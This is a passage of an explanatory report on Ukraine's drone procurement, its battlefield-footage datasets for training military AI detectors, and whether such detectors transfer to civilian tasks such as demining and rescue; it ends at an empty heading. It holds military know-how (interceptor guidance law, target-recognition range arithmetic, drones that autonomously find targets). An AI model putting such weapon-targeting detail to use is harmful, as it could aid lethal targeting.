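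Point values also affect what manufacturers build. When officials doubled the reward for hitting a soldier, they increased the return on developing drones that hunt individual people, a capability with little civilian use.

### Resolution 489: buying a few to find out

Brave1 Market works best for products that already exist and that units know about. For newer ones, the government adopted Resolution 489 on 10 April 2026. Previously the ministry had no separate procedure for buying a new product just to test it, so such products reached units haphazardly. The law firm Asters, in *Defence Innovations, AI and Intellectual Property in the Defence Industrial Sector* (2026), sets out the new sequence:

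1. The ministry collects descriptions of problems at the front and of products that might solve them.
2. It buys a limited quantity under a simplified procedure.
3. Selected units use the product in combat.
4. A report assesses whether the product performs as its maker promised, whether it solves the problem and whether the armed forces should adopt it. Video, log files and intercepted radio traffic can support the findings.
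5. If the report is favourable, the armed forces can adopt the product and, where necessary, codify it, meaning that they register it formally as military equipment. Larger orders can follow.

The ministry can buy the test batch before codification, so a small company can learn whether its idea works before finishing the paperwork. Codification has also become easier. Since March 2026, a maker no longer needs the state to confirm an urgent need for its product before codification, according to Sayenko Kharenko's *Ukraine simplifies the codification of military products* (2026).

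The resolution caps profit at 25% of production cost. If a drone costs UAH 40,000 to make, the manufacturer can add at most UAH 10,000. The cap protects the budget where there may be no competing product to compare prices with, but it gives the manufacturer less reason to cut costs. If the manufacturer lowers the cost to UAH 30,000, its maximum profit falls to UAH 7,500 per drone, and it must sell a third more drones to earn the same amount. Competition for later orders may still push it to cut costs.

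Buying quickly from a single company also creates a risk of corruption. Ukraine's anti-corruption agency (NACP) reviewed the draft and found that it lacked criteria for deciding to buy a particular product. The agency and the ministry then added them, according to NACP's *The Ministry of Defense has developed a mechanism* (2026).

### What volume does to cost

Engineers have long observed that the cost of making something falls by a roughly constant percentage each time total output doubles. This pattern is called the learning curve:

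C(n) = C(1) × n^(−b), where b = −log₂(1 − r)

C(n) is the cost of the nth unit, C(1) is the cost of the first, and r is the share by which cost falls with each doubling. If r is 20%, b is about 0.32.

Suppose a drone costs $500 when its makers have built 100,000, and the cost falls 20% each time total production doubles. Going from 100,000 to 3.2 million drones takes five doublings, which cuts the cost to about $164 ($500 × 0.8⁵). The first doubling takes 100,000 more drones, while the fifth takes 1.6 million. An army that orders a new product in bulk can therefore get through the early doublings quickly, when each additional unit lowers the cost most.

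The formula describes a pattern but does not prove that output causes the savings. Costs also fall over time as materials and machines improve, and cheaper products sell more. War helps to separate these effects because governments order weapons for military reasons, whether or not prices have fallen. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022) studied a large collection of American production data from the Second World War in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* They found that production experience and general technical progress contributed roughly equally to the fall in costs. If the same split applied to the $500 drone, experience alone would have cut its cost by about 43%, to roughly $286, and technical progress would account for the rest of the saving.

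Ilzetzki, in *Learning by Necessity*, found that government orders raised productivity on wartime American aircraft production lines, mainly in plants that were already short of capacity. This suggests that pressure contributed to the gains, because managers who could not add workers or floor space had to find better methods. Orders of the same size might raise productivity much less in a factory with plenty of spare capacity.

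### Which savings civilians can share

Drone costs fell partly because civilian demand had already made the parts cheap. Builders of small attack drones started with the electric motors, speed controllers, lithium batteries and cameras that hobbyists used for racing. Taxes also affect what buyers pay. In May 2026 Ukraine's parliament exempted ground robots from value added tax when suppliers sell them for the defence forces. A farmer who buys the same robot still pays the tax, so civilians do not directly benefit from the saving.

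Many of the parts are sold on the open market. Asters lists electric motors, batteries, controllers, communication modules, cameras, rangefinders and navigation instruments among the parts a ground robot may contain. A company that makes delivery robots or inspects power lines could use all of them. Civilian buyers benefit when a factory that expanded for military orders sells them the same part for less.

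Wartime buying probably does little to lower the cost of ordinary parts. Suppose factories worldwide had already made 100 million of a certain small motor, and 4 million military drones with four motors each added another 16 million. If the cost falls 20% each time cumulative production doubles, those extra motors would lower it by less than 5%, and a sudden rush of military orders might raise prices for a while. Costs could fall much more for parts with a small civilian market. Thermal cameras are a plausible example, since search teams and building inspectors also use them, though export controls cover some of the better models.

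### Open calls and narrow ones in the US Air Force

The best test of how the design of military buying affects companies comes from a peacetime programme, Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR), under which American agencies set aside research money for small companies. The Air Force traditionally asked for proposals on very specific topics, such as a way to "Measure the Health of High Impedance Resistive Materials". In 2018 it added open calls, in which companies could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need.

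*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds of award using applications from 2,283 companies that had not won an SBIR award before. Three evaluators scored each proposal independently, and the Air Force funded proposals in order of rank until the money ran out. Companies just above and just below the cutoff were very similar, so later differences between them probably came from the award. The study followed the companies until early 2023.

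| Effect of winning an award | Open call | Narrow topic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a later military contract outside SBIR | up 11.4 percentage points | no gain |
| Chance of venture capital investment | up 12 points | no gain |
| Chance of a later patent | up 8.9 points | no gain |
| Chance of further SBIR awards | no effect | higher, but only weakly significant |

Open awards achieved this with about $50,000 over three months, compared with $150,000 over nine months for narrow topics. The estimate for military contracts has a wide margin of error. One explanation for the results is that a young company could use an open award to show investors that a very large customer was interested.

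Open calls also attracted younger companies and more companies from places like Silicon Valley, which might account for the difference. Howell and colleagues therefore looked at 507 companies that had applied to a narrow topic before applying to an open call. Open awards still increased their military contracts and patents, but the effect on venture capital was no longer statistically significant after the researchers controlled for company age, size and technology. Among the narrow topics, the less specific ones produced more patents. Both results suggest that openness itself helps, at least with invention.

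The Small Business Technology Council (SBTC 2022), a trade group, complained that an early version of the study did not compare open calls with the successful traditional programme. The later version compares them directly, but only within the Air Force, so it cannot show how open calls would compare with good narrow topics at other agencies. An earlier study by Howell found large benefits from the Energy Department's SBIR grants, whose topics were broader than the Air Force's.

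The study supports only a limited conclusion about civilian benefit. Venture capital and patents are signs that a company is developing something it hopes to sell, but investors may have taken the money from another promising startup, and many patents never become products. A company can also succeed through military sales. The study's main example, Anduril, won an open award in 2019 and had at least $756 million in military contracts by the end of 2023. Many of the other winners were adapting technology they already meant to sell to civilians, who might have got it anyway, though perhaps later or in a poorer form.

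The study also weakens the case that war is necessary. The Air Force introduced open calls without a mobilisation, and in 2022 Congress required every part of the Defense Department with an SBIR programme to use them. War may make officials more willing to try such methods, but governments can also use them in peacetime.

### Do fast purchases produce narrow products?

Soldiers who need something next week will choose whatever defeats this month's threat. A drone tuned to resist one type of jamming may be obsolete when the enemy changes frequency. Civilian operators would want motors that last for hundreds of flights and batteries that survive years of charging, but many attack drones fly only once, so their makers have little reason to design either. Narrow ordering has become easier. In August 2026 TechRadar's *Ukraine just launched a shocking system letting soldiers custom-order strike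 drones* reported that units could order drones built to their exact specifications. Howell and colleagues found that narrow specifications brought no gain in patents or venture capital, which gives some support to the objection that urgent military buying produces designs with little civilian use.

However, a company can keep the skills it gains from making a short-lived product. If it redesigns its drone every few weeks, it learns to change suppliers, update software and restart production quickly, and it can use those skills to make crop-spraying drones after the war. Unlike with the Air Force's narrow research topics, the units that will fly the drones write Ukraine's custom orders. Those units can report faults within days, whereas a company working on a narrow Air Force topic might never hear from a user.

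Ukraine also spends more on reusable drones than the number of attack drones it buys suggests. In the first nine months of 2026, units ordered more interceptors than anything else but spent the most money on bombers. A bomber normally drops its load and returns, so its maker has to care about lifting capacity, battery life and repairs. Parcel delivery companies have similar needs, but their drones must also fly safely over people.

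The objection therefore holds for many finished products, especially single-use drones designed to hit one kind of target. It is weaker for production skills and reusable aircraft.

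## How Ukraine turns drone footage into trained models

Ukraine's army keeps the video from single-use attack drones, which are destroyed on their first mission. The defence ministry has built a system that checks and labels such footage and trains software on it, and in 2026 the ministry began letting outside companies train their own models in the system. Civilian AI could gain from the footage, from model weights trained on it, or only from what engineers learn in the process, depending on how the system works and what its rules let people take out.

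### From the camera to DELTA

Thousands of daylight cameras and infrared sensors along the front supply the footage, according to the UK government. Daylight cameras show enough detail for an annotator to tell one type of vehicle from another. Infrared sensors record heat, so they work at night and show warm engines clearly against cold ground, but their pictures are coarser. A tank looks different in infrared after an hour's driving than after a night parked in the cold, so a detector that has to work around the clock needs examples of both.

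Crews send their video to DELTA, the military's information-sharing system. On 6 August 2025, then defence minister Denys Shmyhal signed an order that allowed the armed forces to use DELTA at every level, according to dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology news site. A common system helps with training models because recordings from many brigades end up in one place. If each brigade kept its own archive, someone would have to gather the files and reconcile the different names that units give to the same vehicle.

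DELTA records more than 6,600 hits on enemy targets a day, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine. If crews filmed every hit from two angles, as the e-Points scheme requires, the army would collect over 13,000 strike clips a day, in addition to reconnaissance video that shows no strikes.

### How a claim for points becomes a label

Companies that need labelled images normally pay people to label them. Ukraine gets some of this labelling done when officials check units' claims for e-Points. An official must determine what a unit hit before crediting it, so an approved claim comes with footage, a target category and a result, all of which the official has reviewed.

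Drone footage is unusual because it can show the result of a strike. Public photo collections can show a developer what a lorry looks like, but hardly any show the same lorry before and after an explosion. With enough such pairs, a developer could train a model to judge whether a strike succeeded.

Rejected claims might be useful too. If a crew reports a howitzer and the official recognises it as a wooden decoy, the clip shows something a detector should ignore. The ministry has not said whether it keeps such clips for training.

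Even an approved claim is only a rough label, because it covers a whole clip and a detector learns from boxes in single frames. A 20-second clip at 30 frames a second has 600 frames, and somebody has to mark the tank's position as it grows from perhaps a few pixels wide to filling the picture. Annotators commonly draw the box in a few frames, use tracking software to place it in the others, and correct the software's mistakes. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so annotators often keep only one or two for each second of video. The 5 million annotated frames in Avengers Labs would represent about 1,400 hours of flying at one frame a second, but only 46 hours at thirty frames a second.

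Paying for strikes can also distort the labels. A crew has a reason to report the more valuable of two possible targets, so the mistakes officials miss will tend to overstate the target's value. A detector can tolerate a fair number of random labelling mistakes because they pull it in different directions, but it will learn a consistent one. The second video offers some protection against this.

Strike claims also cover only part of what a model needs to learn. *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI*, an article from the Ukrainian government-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, lists other things to learn, such as how drones behave under jamming and how air defence reacts under pressure. Someone has to find and label footage of these separately.

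### Training, deployment and new footage

Outside developers train models without handling the footage. Yurii Myronenko, the ministry's inspector general, told UNITED24 Media that developers submit their training and validation code to a secure platform, which runs it. According to the outlet, the platform follows security guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and large firms audit it every year.

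Validation means testing a model on frames it did not train on. Consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so if a developer splits them at random, near-copies of the training frames end up in the test set and the model's score is too high. Splitting the footage by flight avoids this. Splitting it by date is a harder test, because a model trained on footage up to May has to handle June's camouflage and weather, much as it would at the front.

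Some of the finished software runs inside DELTA, where a tool called Vezha searches drone video and marks possible targets. Other models run on a small computer aboard the drone, because a drone that has lost its radio link can't rely on a distant server. Some software guides a drone to a target the operator has picked. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine also describes missions in which a drone enters an assigned area, finds a target by itself and acts on the logic of its mission. Myronenko has said that the decision to attack ultimately lies with the operator, which is consistent with the ministry's description only if choosing the area counts as making that decision.

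New flights then produce new footage, and the cycle starts again.

### Avengers Labs

The Centre for Innovation and Development of Defence Technologies, the ministry team that developed DELTA, also built Avengers Labs. In March 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, announced that partners would be able to train models on it. At the time, the collection held millions of annotated frames from tens of thousands of combat flights, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield*.

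On 10 August the ministry put the Avengers Labs total at 5 million frames. The maize researchers started from weights trained on COCO, a public collection of a little over 200,000 labelled pictures. Avengers Labs is about 25 times as large, but frames from one flight look much more alike than COCO's photographs of unrelated scenes.

The ministry published that figure while it had no minister. President Zelenskyy had dismissed Fedorov on 15 July, according to Livingstone's *Fedorov out as Ukraine’s defense minister in major government shake-up* (2026). Parliament approved his successor, Yevhen Khmara, on 19 August, according to China Daily's *Ukraine approves new defense minister* (2026). The change does not seem to have slowed the programme, which opened to British companies under Khmara.

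The ministry trained the target detection system in DELTA on the Avengers frames. The system processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and, the ministry says, finds 70% of all enemy targets in real time.

More than 30 Ukrainian defence companies were using Avengers Labs by late September, and three developments tested there were in use at the front, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Britain to test drone AI on Ukraine’s Avengers Labs platform* (2026). Companies get data suited to their product. Ruslan Prylypko of Aerorozvidka, a volunteer group that helped develop Ukraine's drones, told CEPA, an American policy institute, that a company building an interceptor for Russia's Shahed attack drones, for example, needs thousands of pictures of Shaheds from different angles and none of tanks or trenches.

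### Brave1 Dataroom

Brave1 Dataroom is a separate platform, run through the government's defence technology agency and built on software from Palantir, an American data analysis company. The ministry launched it in January 2026, the month Fedorov became minister. It started with data on aerial targets because Russia was attacking with so many drones that Ukraine wanted interceptors that could find and hit them without constant attention from a pilot. Service members collected the data, and Ukrainian developers must pass a security check to use it, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*.

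The datasets contain ordinary and thermal images of aerial targets, taken by different sensors in different weather and at different times of day. Open sky has less clutter to confuse a detector than a village or a tree line, but a Shahed may cover only a few pixels until the interceptor is close, and at that size it can be hard to tell from a bird or a friendly drone. Companies can use the platform for the whole task, from spotting the target to steering towards it.

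By June 2026 more than 100 Ukrainian companies had access to the Brave1 Dataroom, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. The ministry says real data significantly improves accuracy and shortens reaction times, but gives no figures for either.

Palantir's rights to the data are unclear. EconoTimes' *Ukraine Gives Vetted Defense Developers Battlefield Data Through Palantir Software* notes that the government's announcements do not specify who owns the datasets, the financial terms, or whether Palantir may keep the data or use it elsewhere. In 2020 Palantir wrote that it does not and cannot reuse clients' data for its own purposes, but that was a general policy published years before this agreement. Valerii Markus, a Ukrainian serviceman and former chief sergeant, has publicly asked what Ukraine receives in return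 for its combat data. Palantir also sells to civilian customers, so its contract with Ukraine could matter to civilian AI as much as any rule for Ukrainian start-ups.

### Half a million hours from an American company

In June 2026 the American AI company Enabled Intelligence released another collection, with more than 500,000 hours of drone footage from the war. Zavadska (2026) reported in *Half a Million Hours of Ukraine Drone Footage Added to AI Dataset* that the collection was available to NATO and Ukrainian users and that the company recommended it for military drones, intelligence gathering and target recognition.

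Half a million hours is 57 years of continuous video, but it can't be compared directly with the 5 million frames in Avengers Labs because a count of hours doesn't show how many frames people have labelled. Unlabelled video is still useful. For example, a model can learn from it how scenes change from one frame to the next before training on a smaller labelled set.

The release also shows that Ukraine's defence ministry does not control all the footage of the war. Other collections can have different owners and terms, even if the ministry's rules for Avengers Labs are strict.

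### What outsiders may take away

On 12 March 2026, the Ukrainian government adopted Resolution 310, which set up an experimental project that lets companies use the ministry's software to train and test military AI. According to the law firm Asters, a company applies by letter and the ministry reviews the proposal within 30 days. Asters says eligible companies include defence contractors, suppliers to the ministry's procurement agency and enterprises critical to the armed forces. A start-up that makes only farm robots would probably not qualify.

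The ministry gives companies no direct access that would let them extract, copy, transfer or publish its footage. Their licences are non-exclusive, so the ministry can offer the same access to their competitors. Each agreement sets the territory and period of permitted use. Ukrainian companies pay nothing for the rights.

The resolution also classes the project's outputs, including AI models, as military-purpose goods. This classification seems to depend on where a company developed a model, not on what the model does, so a model that only recognises roads would presumably count too. The ministry needs authorisation from the State Export Control Service to export such goods.

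It is less clear whether a company may take trained weights off the platform. Some models must leave it in some form, because they run on drones at the front. Asters describes the ban on copying footage in detail but mentions no rule on trained weights. The territory and confidentiality clauses in a company's agreement with the ministry might settle the matter, but those agreements are not public.

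The ministry has a technical reason to be careful about a model's weights. A small detector for a drone might have 3 million of them, or 6 megabytes at two bytes each. Five million frames at 200 kilobytes each would take up a terabyte, over 150,000 times as much. The weights therefore cannot contain the whole collection, but a dishonest developer could in principle write code that hides a few dozen pictures in them. To catch this, the ministry would have to inspect either the code or the finished file. A leak of the detector itself would be a larger loss for Ukraine, because anyone with the file could study what it recognises and work out how to evade it.

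The public terms also do not address civilian use. The project's stated purpose is military, and because of how its models are classified, a foreign company would need an export licence to use the weights in any civilian product. Nothing made public permits a company to retrain a model for civilian work or expressly forbids it, so a company that wanted to do this would have to negotiate.

Two other sets of Ukrainian rules might apply:

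- Since July 2026, approved companies have been able to export military technology under permit. The foreign buyer may use the technology but not sub-license it, and any resale of goods made with it needs Ukraine's written permission, according to AVELLUM's *Ukraine opens controlled exports of weapons and defence technologies*. The permit fee is 20–30% of the value, as Chambers' *New procedure for the export of weapons and defence technologies* explains.
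- Rules from August 2026 let Ukrainians and foreigners license defence inventions that the state owns. Baker McKenzie's *Ukraine licensing of state owned defense IP* (2026) lists scientific research among the purposes that can qualify for a free licence.

The research licence comes closest to allowing civilian use. It may not help with Avengers Labs, however, because a company that trains a model with its own code might own the model or share ownership with the state, depending on the agreement.

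Developers can at least keep what they have learned. After twenty training runs on combat footage, an engineer knows which designs cope with blurred or broken video and can apply that to a bridge-inspection drone. Confidentiality terms may stop the engineer from publishing it.

### Britain's access

Foreign governments and companies had wanted Ukraine's data for some time. Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models* (2026) explained that such data is crucial for training models to recognise how people and machines behave on a battlefield. On 24 August 2026, Zelenskyy and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, signed a declaration that made Britain the first foreign partner with access to Avengers Labs.

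"First" needs some qualification. Ukraine had already shared combat data with allies for AI training, as Livingstone noted, but had not let a foreign country use the platform itself. *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that Fedorov announced a similar partnership in April that would give German partners data from DELTA.

The UK government's *Joint Declaration of Intent*, which the two leaders signed, creates no legal obligations. It calls for safeguards on data, intellectual property and export controls under each country's laws, and lets the two governments share the results with trusted allies if both agree. It promises further arrangements within a few months. It describes only military uses. The hopes for air traffic control and railways appear in the accompanying press release, which also describes pilot projects with British companies.

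On 25 September, the British defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for the platform, especially technology that keeps working when communications are poor or satellite navigation is unavailable. Navigation without satellites would also be valuable to civilian pilots and ship operators, so it may be the most promising part of the British programme for civilian use.

Ukraine keeps the dataset inside the secure system. It also anonymises the data that British companies use and releases it after a delay, to protect soldiers who are still fighting. The delay matters less for a civilian product than for a military one, since roads and fields look much the same six months later. Anonymising may be a bigger problem for civilian developers. If it removes the locations, for example, they cannot easily check whether a model works in places it was not trained on.

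### Which footage reaches the collection

Even a perfectly labelled collection can misrepresent the war, because the footage is not a random sample. Myronenko told UNITED24 Media that data with direct operational relevance has priority. That is sensible for an army, but it means the collection will have few examples of common, unimportant things.

The points scheme has a similar effect. A unit earns nothing for filming an empty road or a farmer's tractor, but it has good reason to film an infantryman, especially since officials doubled the reward. The mix of targets in the strike footage therefore reflects the ministry's point values as well as the makeup of the enemy's forces.

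Successful strikes also leave better records than failures. Suppose a stretch of front has 60 vehicles in the open and 40 under camouflage, and crews hit half of the exposed vehicles but only a tenth of the hidden ones. Their strike footage would show 30 exposed vehicles and 4 hidden ones. Hidden vehicles make up 40% of those at the front but only 12% of those in the footage, so a detector trained on it gets the least practice on the targets it is most likely to miss. If a drone flies past a gun and nobody notices, an annotator might even label the footage as having no target.

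Jamming has a similar effect. A drone that loses its video link shortly before impact may leave no usable proof, so the strike footage probably contains too high a share of clear pictures. Reconnaissance video can fill some of these gaps, but only if annotators spend time on flights that earned no points.

The software can reinforce the bias. If staff look first at video that the detector has flagged, the next batch of labelled frames will contain more of what it already recognises. Developers can correct for this by also labelling a random sample of video that the detector did not flag. The ministry has not reported doing so.

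Equipment also changes quickly. CEPA explains that Russian crews fit cages, improvised armour and camouflage to their vehicles, so a model trained on older pictures may no longer recognise a tank. The ministry keeps adding footage, which helps, but some of the 5 million frames show vehicles that now look different. A developer might do better with the newest 500,000 frames than with the whole collection, and British companies receive even the newest ones late.

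Not all of these faults matter for civilian uses. A company that wants software to recognise ordinary cars in infrared can ignore whether the tanks in the data have cages, but the shortage of tractors and empty roads matters a good deal because its product would have to work in such scenes.

### What a detection rate of 70% means

The ministry has not published how it arrived at its figure of 70% of all enemy targets. A detection rate depends on the total number of targets, including those the system missed. Suppose analysts mark 100 targets in a set of videos and the system finds 70 of them. If the footage also contains 40 targets that neither the analysts nor the system noticed, the true rate is 70 out of 140, or 50%.

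It also matters whether the figure refers to targets or frames. A drone may watch the same vehicle for many frames, and the system needs to notice it only once. If the chance of spotting it in one frame is p, the chance of spotting it at least once in n frames is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A detector with a 10% chance of spotting a vehicle in any one frame has about a 72% chance of spotting it at least once in 12 independent frames. Real frames are not independent, because a vehicle that is hard to see in one frame is usually hard to see in the next, so the system would need to watch for longer. Still, a detector that is weak on single frames could find 70% of targets. Such a detector would be good enough for a circling reconnaissance drone but poor for a camera that sees each object only for a moment.

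The biggest omission is the false alarm rate. A detector gives every box a confidence score, and its developer chooses the score above which it reports a box. A system might find 50 of 100 targets with 10 false alarms at a strict setting, and 85 with 400 false alarms at a loose one. The detection rate alone does not show how good a detector is, since a developer can raise it by accepting more false alarms. If each of the 100,000 monthly streams produced five false alarms, operators would need to dismiss nearly 17,000 a day.

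Other published figures differ. CEPA cites the ministry as saying that automatic detection supports the targeting of more than 2,000 Russian assets a day, or about 60,000 a month. UNITED24 Media says Vezha helps detect "thousands" of potential targets a month. The two sources probably counted different things, and neither reports how often the software is wrong.

Companies on Avengers Labs can measure false alarms when they run their validation code, so some of them probably have the missing numbers. Confidentiality terms in their agreements may prevent them from publishing the results.

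## Whether systems built for war work in civilian settings

A mountain rescue team using a Ukrainian battlefield detector would apply it to scenes missing from its training data. The detector might miss an injured hiker because the people in its training images were soldiers, or mistake sun-warmed boulders for engines. Engineers can measure both faults before anyone relies on the software. The best public measurements come from civilian research on landmine detection, which is similar enough to battlefield use to show how much accuracy can fall when a system is moved to a new place.

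### How a change of scene defeats a detector

Training reduces a detector's average error on the images its developers collected, but does not guarantee a low error on other images. New images may look different because they show grass instead of mud, come from another camera model, or were taken from a lower-flying drone, which makes everything appear larger. The correct label can also change, since an army may treat a person lying in a field at night as a target, while a rescue team may treat the same person as a casualty. A detector whose only label for people is "infantry" cannot help rescuers decide whether someone is a casualty.

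Some of what a detector learns carries over to a new setting. Its early layers respond to edges and textures, which occur in almost any picture, while later layers respond to combinations typical of particular objects, such as a turret with a barrel. To adapt a detector, a developer usually fine-tunes it by replacing the final layer, which assigns class names, and retraining the rest with small adjustments on labelled pictures from the new setting. Fine-tuning often takes thousands of pictures, where training from scratch would take hundreds of thousands. Someone still has to collect and label those pictures in the place where the detector will work.

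Armies also have to keep retraining their models, as the Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American think tank, and *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the think tank CSIS, found. According to UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine’s Battlefield AI Do?*, Ukraine's defence ministry said in 2025 that its system identified about 70% of enemy equipment. It gave the same figure in August 2026. Perhaps a year of new data only kept pace with Russian countermeasures, or perhaps the ministry repeated an old number.

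### Six capabilities and their civilian tasks

The table lists wartime capabilities roughly from the most general to the most specific.

| Wartime capability | Possible civilian tasks | What developers must redo |
|---|---|---|
| Running models on small chips | Almost any drone, camera or robot | Compress the civilian model in the same way |
| Tracking an object between frames | Counting livestock, following a drifting swimmer | The detector that feeds the tracker, and its assumptions about movement |
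| Navigating without satellites | Inspection, delivery, backup for ships | Reference pictures of the new area, and accuracy near people |
| Thermal imaging | Search and rescue, power lines, crops | Object classes, poses and often temperature calibration |
| Spotting small objects from the air | Mine clearance, search, weed control | Most object classes, and the flying height |
| Steering to a moving object | Landing on a ship or lorry, filming athletes | The last seconds of flight |

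To fit a model on a drone's small computer, engineers store each weight with fewer bits, which is called quantisation. If the weights lie between −1.27 and 1.27, each can be stored as a whole number from −127 to 127, which the chip multiplies by 0.01. A weight of 0.437 becomes 44, which stands for 0.44. At one byte per weight instead of four, a model with 3 million weights takes up 3 megabytes instead of 12, usually with little loss of accuracy. The method works for any model, but phone makers were compressing image software long before this war.

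Tracking is nearly as general. A tracker predicts an object's next position from its recent movement, searches nearby for a detection and corrects its estimate. The arithmetic is the same for a lorry and a cow, although a tracker tuned to vehicles may lose an animal that turns sharply.

Without satellite signals, a drone can estimate its position by adding up its measured accelerations, but small errors grow fast:

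position error = ½ b t²

If a drone tracks its position only by measuring its own acceleration, a constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared puts it 18 metres off after one minute and 1.8 kilometres off after ten. Developers therefore add a camera and software that compares the ground with stored satellite pictures. A civilian operator would need pictures of its own area, which might be easier to match than land under shellfire. Snow, open water and unbroken forest are difficult to match everywhere.

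Civilians may need more accuracy than soldiers do. UKDI, the British defence ministry's innovation body, has asked companies for drone navigation that is accurate to at least 50 metres without satellites. That would bring an inspection drone back to the right stretch of pipeline, but a delivery drone that was 50 metres off could leave a parcel at the wrong house. Civilians would also gain less. CSIS reports that autonomous navigation makes drone strikes three to four times more likely to succeed, largely because drones no longer depend on a pilot's skill and a radio link that the enemy can jam, but few delivery companies have to fly through jamming. Civilian researchers also already had methods for flying without GPS. *UAVs Meet LLMs* (Tian, Lin et al., 2025), a survey of drone research, describes drones that build a map from their own cameras and locate themselves on it as they fly.

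Thermal imaging suits search and rescue because a warm person stands out against cold ground. Combat footage mostly shows soldiers who are moving or hiding, so a rescue service would have to add images of people lying still, children, and bodies half covered by snow or branches. Inspecting power lines is further from the military task. Inspectors need to know whether one joint is ten degrees hotter than the next, which requires a camera that measures temperature. A model trained on the outlines of vehicles is little help. Farmers looking for crops that need water require still finer measurements, since the leaves may be only a degree or two warmer than those of well-watered plants.

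How far away a detector can recognise something depends on the object's size as well as on the software. The number of pixels an object covers is approximately

n = f L / (p R)

where f is the lens's focal length, L is the object's length, p is the width of one pixel on the sensor and R is the distance. With a 50-millimetre lens and 5-micrometre pixels, a 7-metre tank covers 70 pixels at one kilometre. A butterfly mine, a small Soviet-designed mine about 12 centimetres wide, would cover barely one. The drone would have to come down to 30 metres for the mine to cover 40. CSIS reports that Ukrainian target recognition now works at an average of one kilometre in combat, up from 300 metres, but a demining team can't use that range.

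Steering towards a moving object changes most in civilian hands. Many interceptors use proportional navigation:

a = N V ω

The interceptor's sideways acceleration a depends on the closing speed V, on how fast the direction to the target is turning (ω), and on a constant N, usually between 3 and 5. If that direction stays fixed while the distance shrinks, the interceptor will hit the target, so it steers until ω is zero. A drone landing on a moving lorry, however, has to arrive with almost no closing speed and pull away if somebody steps in front of it. Its developers could keep the software that holds the lorry in view, but they would have to write and test new software for the final approach.

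### Rare targets

Suppose a detector finds 70% of targets, as the Ukrainian ministry reports for its own system, and raises a false alarm on 1 in every 1,000 frames without a target. The second number is an assumption. The share of alarms that are real is

P = d r / (d r + f (1 − r))

where d is the detection rate, f is the false alarm rate and r is the share of frames that contain a target. For a million frames, the same detector gives these results:

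| Frames with a target | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 14,000 | 980 | 93% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 700 | 999 | 41% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.7 on average | 1,000 | 0.07% |

The first row might represent a busy stretch of the front, and the last row a camera watching a remote railway line. At one frame a second, the railway camera would record a million frames in less than 12 days. Its guards would receive about 86 false alarms a day and, on average, one real alarm every 16 or 17 days. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall by a factor of about 1,400.

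Besides requiring a higher confidence score, developers can wait for a second frame to confirm the first, but a rock that resembles a crouching person will probably still resemble one a second later. Adding a different kind of sensor helps more because it makes different mistakes. If a thermal and a daylight detector each had the rates above, and their errors were independent, requiring both to agree would cut false alarms to 1 in a million frames and the detection rate to 49%. If one frame in a million contained a target, only a third of the alarms would be real.

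### A detector trained in Italy and tested in America

*SULAND_v2* (Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest test of domain shift on a task left behind by war. It uses 33,771 colour images of harmless stand-ins for two small anti-personnel mines, the butterfly and the starfish. Most of the images were taken in Italy, on grass and gravel in sun, cloud and shade. The other 4,436 come from the United States and have different vegetation, slopes, distances and camera angles.

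The team trained 35 versions of nine kinds of detector on Italian images only, then tested each on Italian images it had not seen and on the American ones. The main score, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 1 and rewards a detector both for finding mines and for being right when it reports one. A box counts as correct if its intersection over union with the human box is at least 0.5. Four of the 35 show the range:

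| Detector | Score in Italy | Score in the US | Mines found in the US | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv12-Small | 0.908 | 0.470 | 39.7% | 401 |
| RF-DETR-Large | 0.880 | 0.799 | 67.5% | 22 |
| Faster R-CNN (ResNet-101) | 0.865 | 0.746 | 57.5% | 52 |
| RT-DETR-XLarge | 0.788 | 0.187 | 18.4% | 110 |

All 35 detectors did worse on the American pictures. The one with the best Italian score lost almost half of it, so a buyer who saw only the Italian results would have chosen badly. RF-DETR-Large, the most robust detector in the test, is one of the hardest to fit on a drone because it has 135 million weights, against 9 million for YOLOv12-Small, and processed only 22 images a second on a data-centre processor.

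Faulty labels had hidden some of this. When the team checked an earlier release of the same pictures by hand, it found unlabeled mines, boxes around empty ground, and American labels with the two mine types swapped. Correcting the swap alone raised the average American score of five unchanged detectors from about 10% to 35%. Training on the corrected labels then raised their average score in Italy from 60.4% to 87.5%, but in America only from 38.4% to 42.9%. These results are a reason to doubt that the size of the Ukrainian collection will make up for its coming from one war.

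The test covers only two mine types and one change of country. Terrain, distance and camera angle all changed together, so it cannot show which of them hurt performance. About 81% of the American pictures contain a mine, while most pictures of real land show none, so results on the American pictures would overstate how often a detector is right in the field. The cameras also cannot see buried mines. Lekhak and colleagues say such detectors can aid surveys but should not be used to declare an area safe.

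The study is also relevant to whether civilian detection work depended on the war. Nearly all the detectors started from weights trained on COCO, as the maize detector did. Jasper Baur and colleagues published work on finding butterfly mines in drone images in 2020 and 2021, before Russia's full-scale invasion. Their detector scored 99.3% on partly unfamiliar test scenes and 71.5% on completely unfamiliar ones.

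### Civilian uses so far

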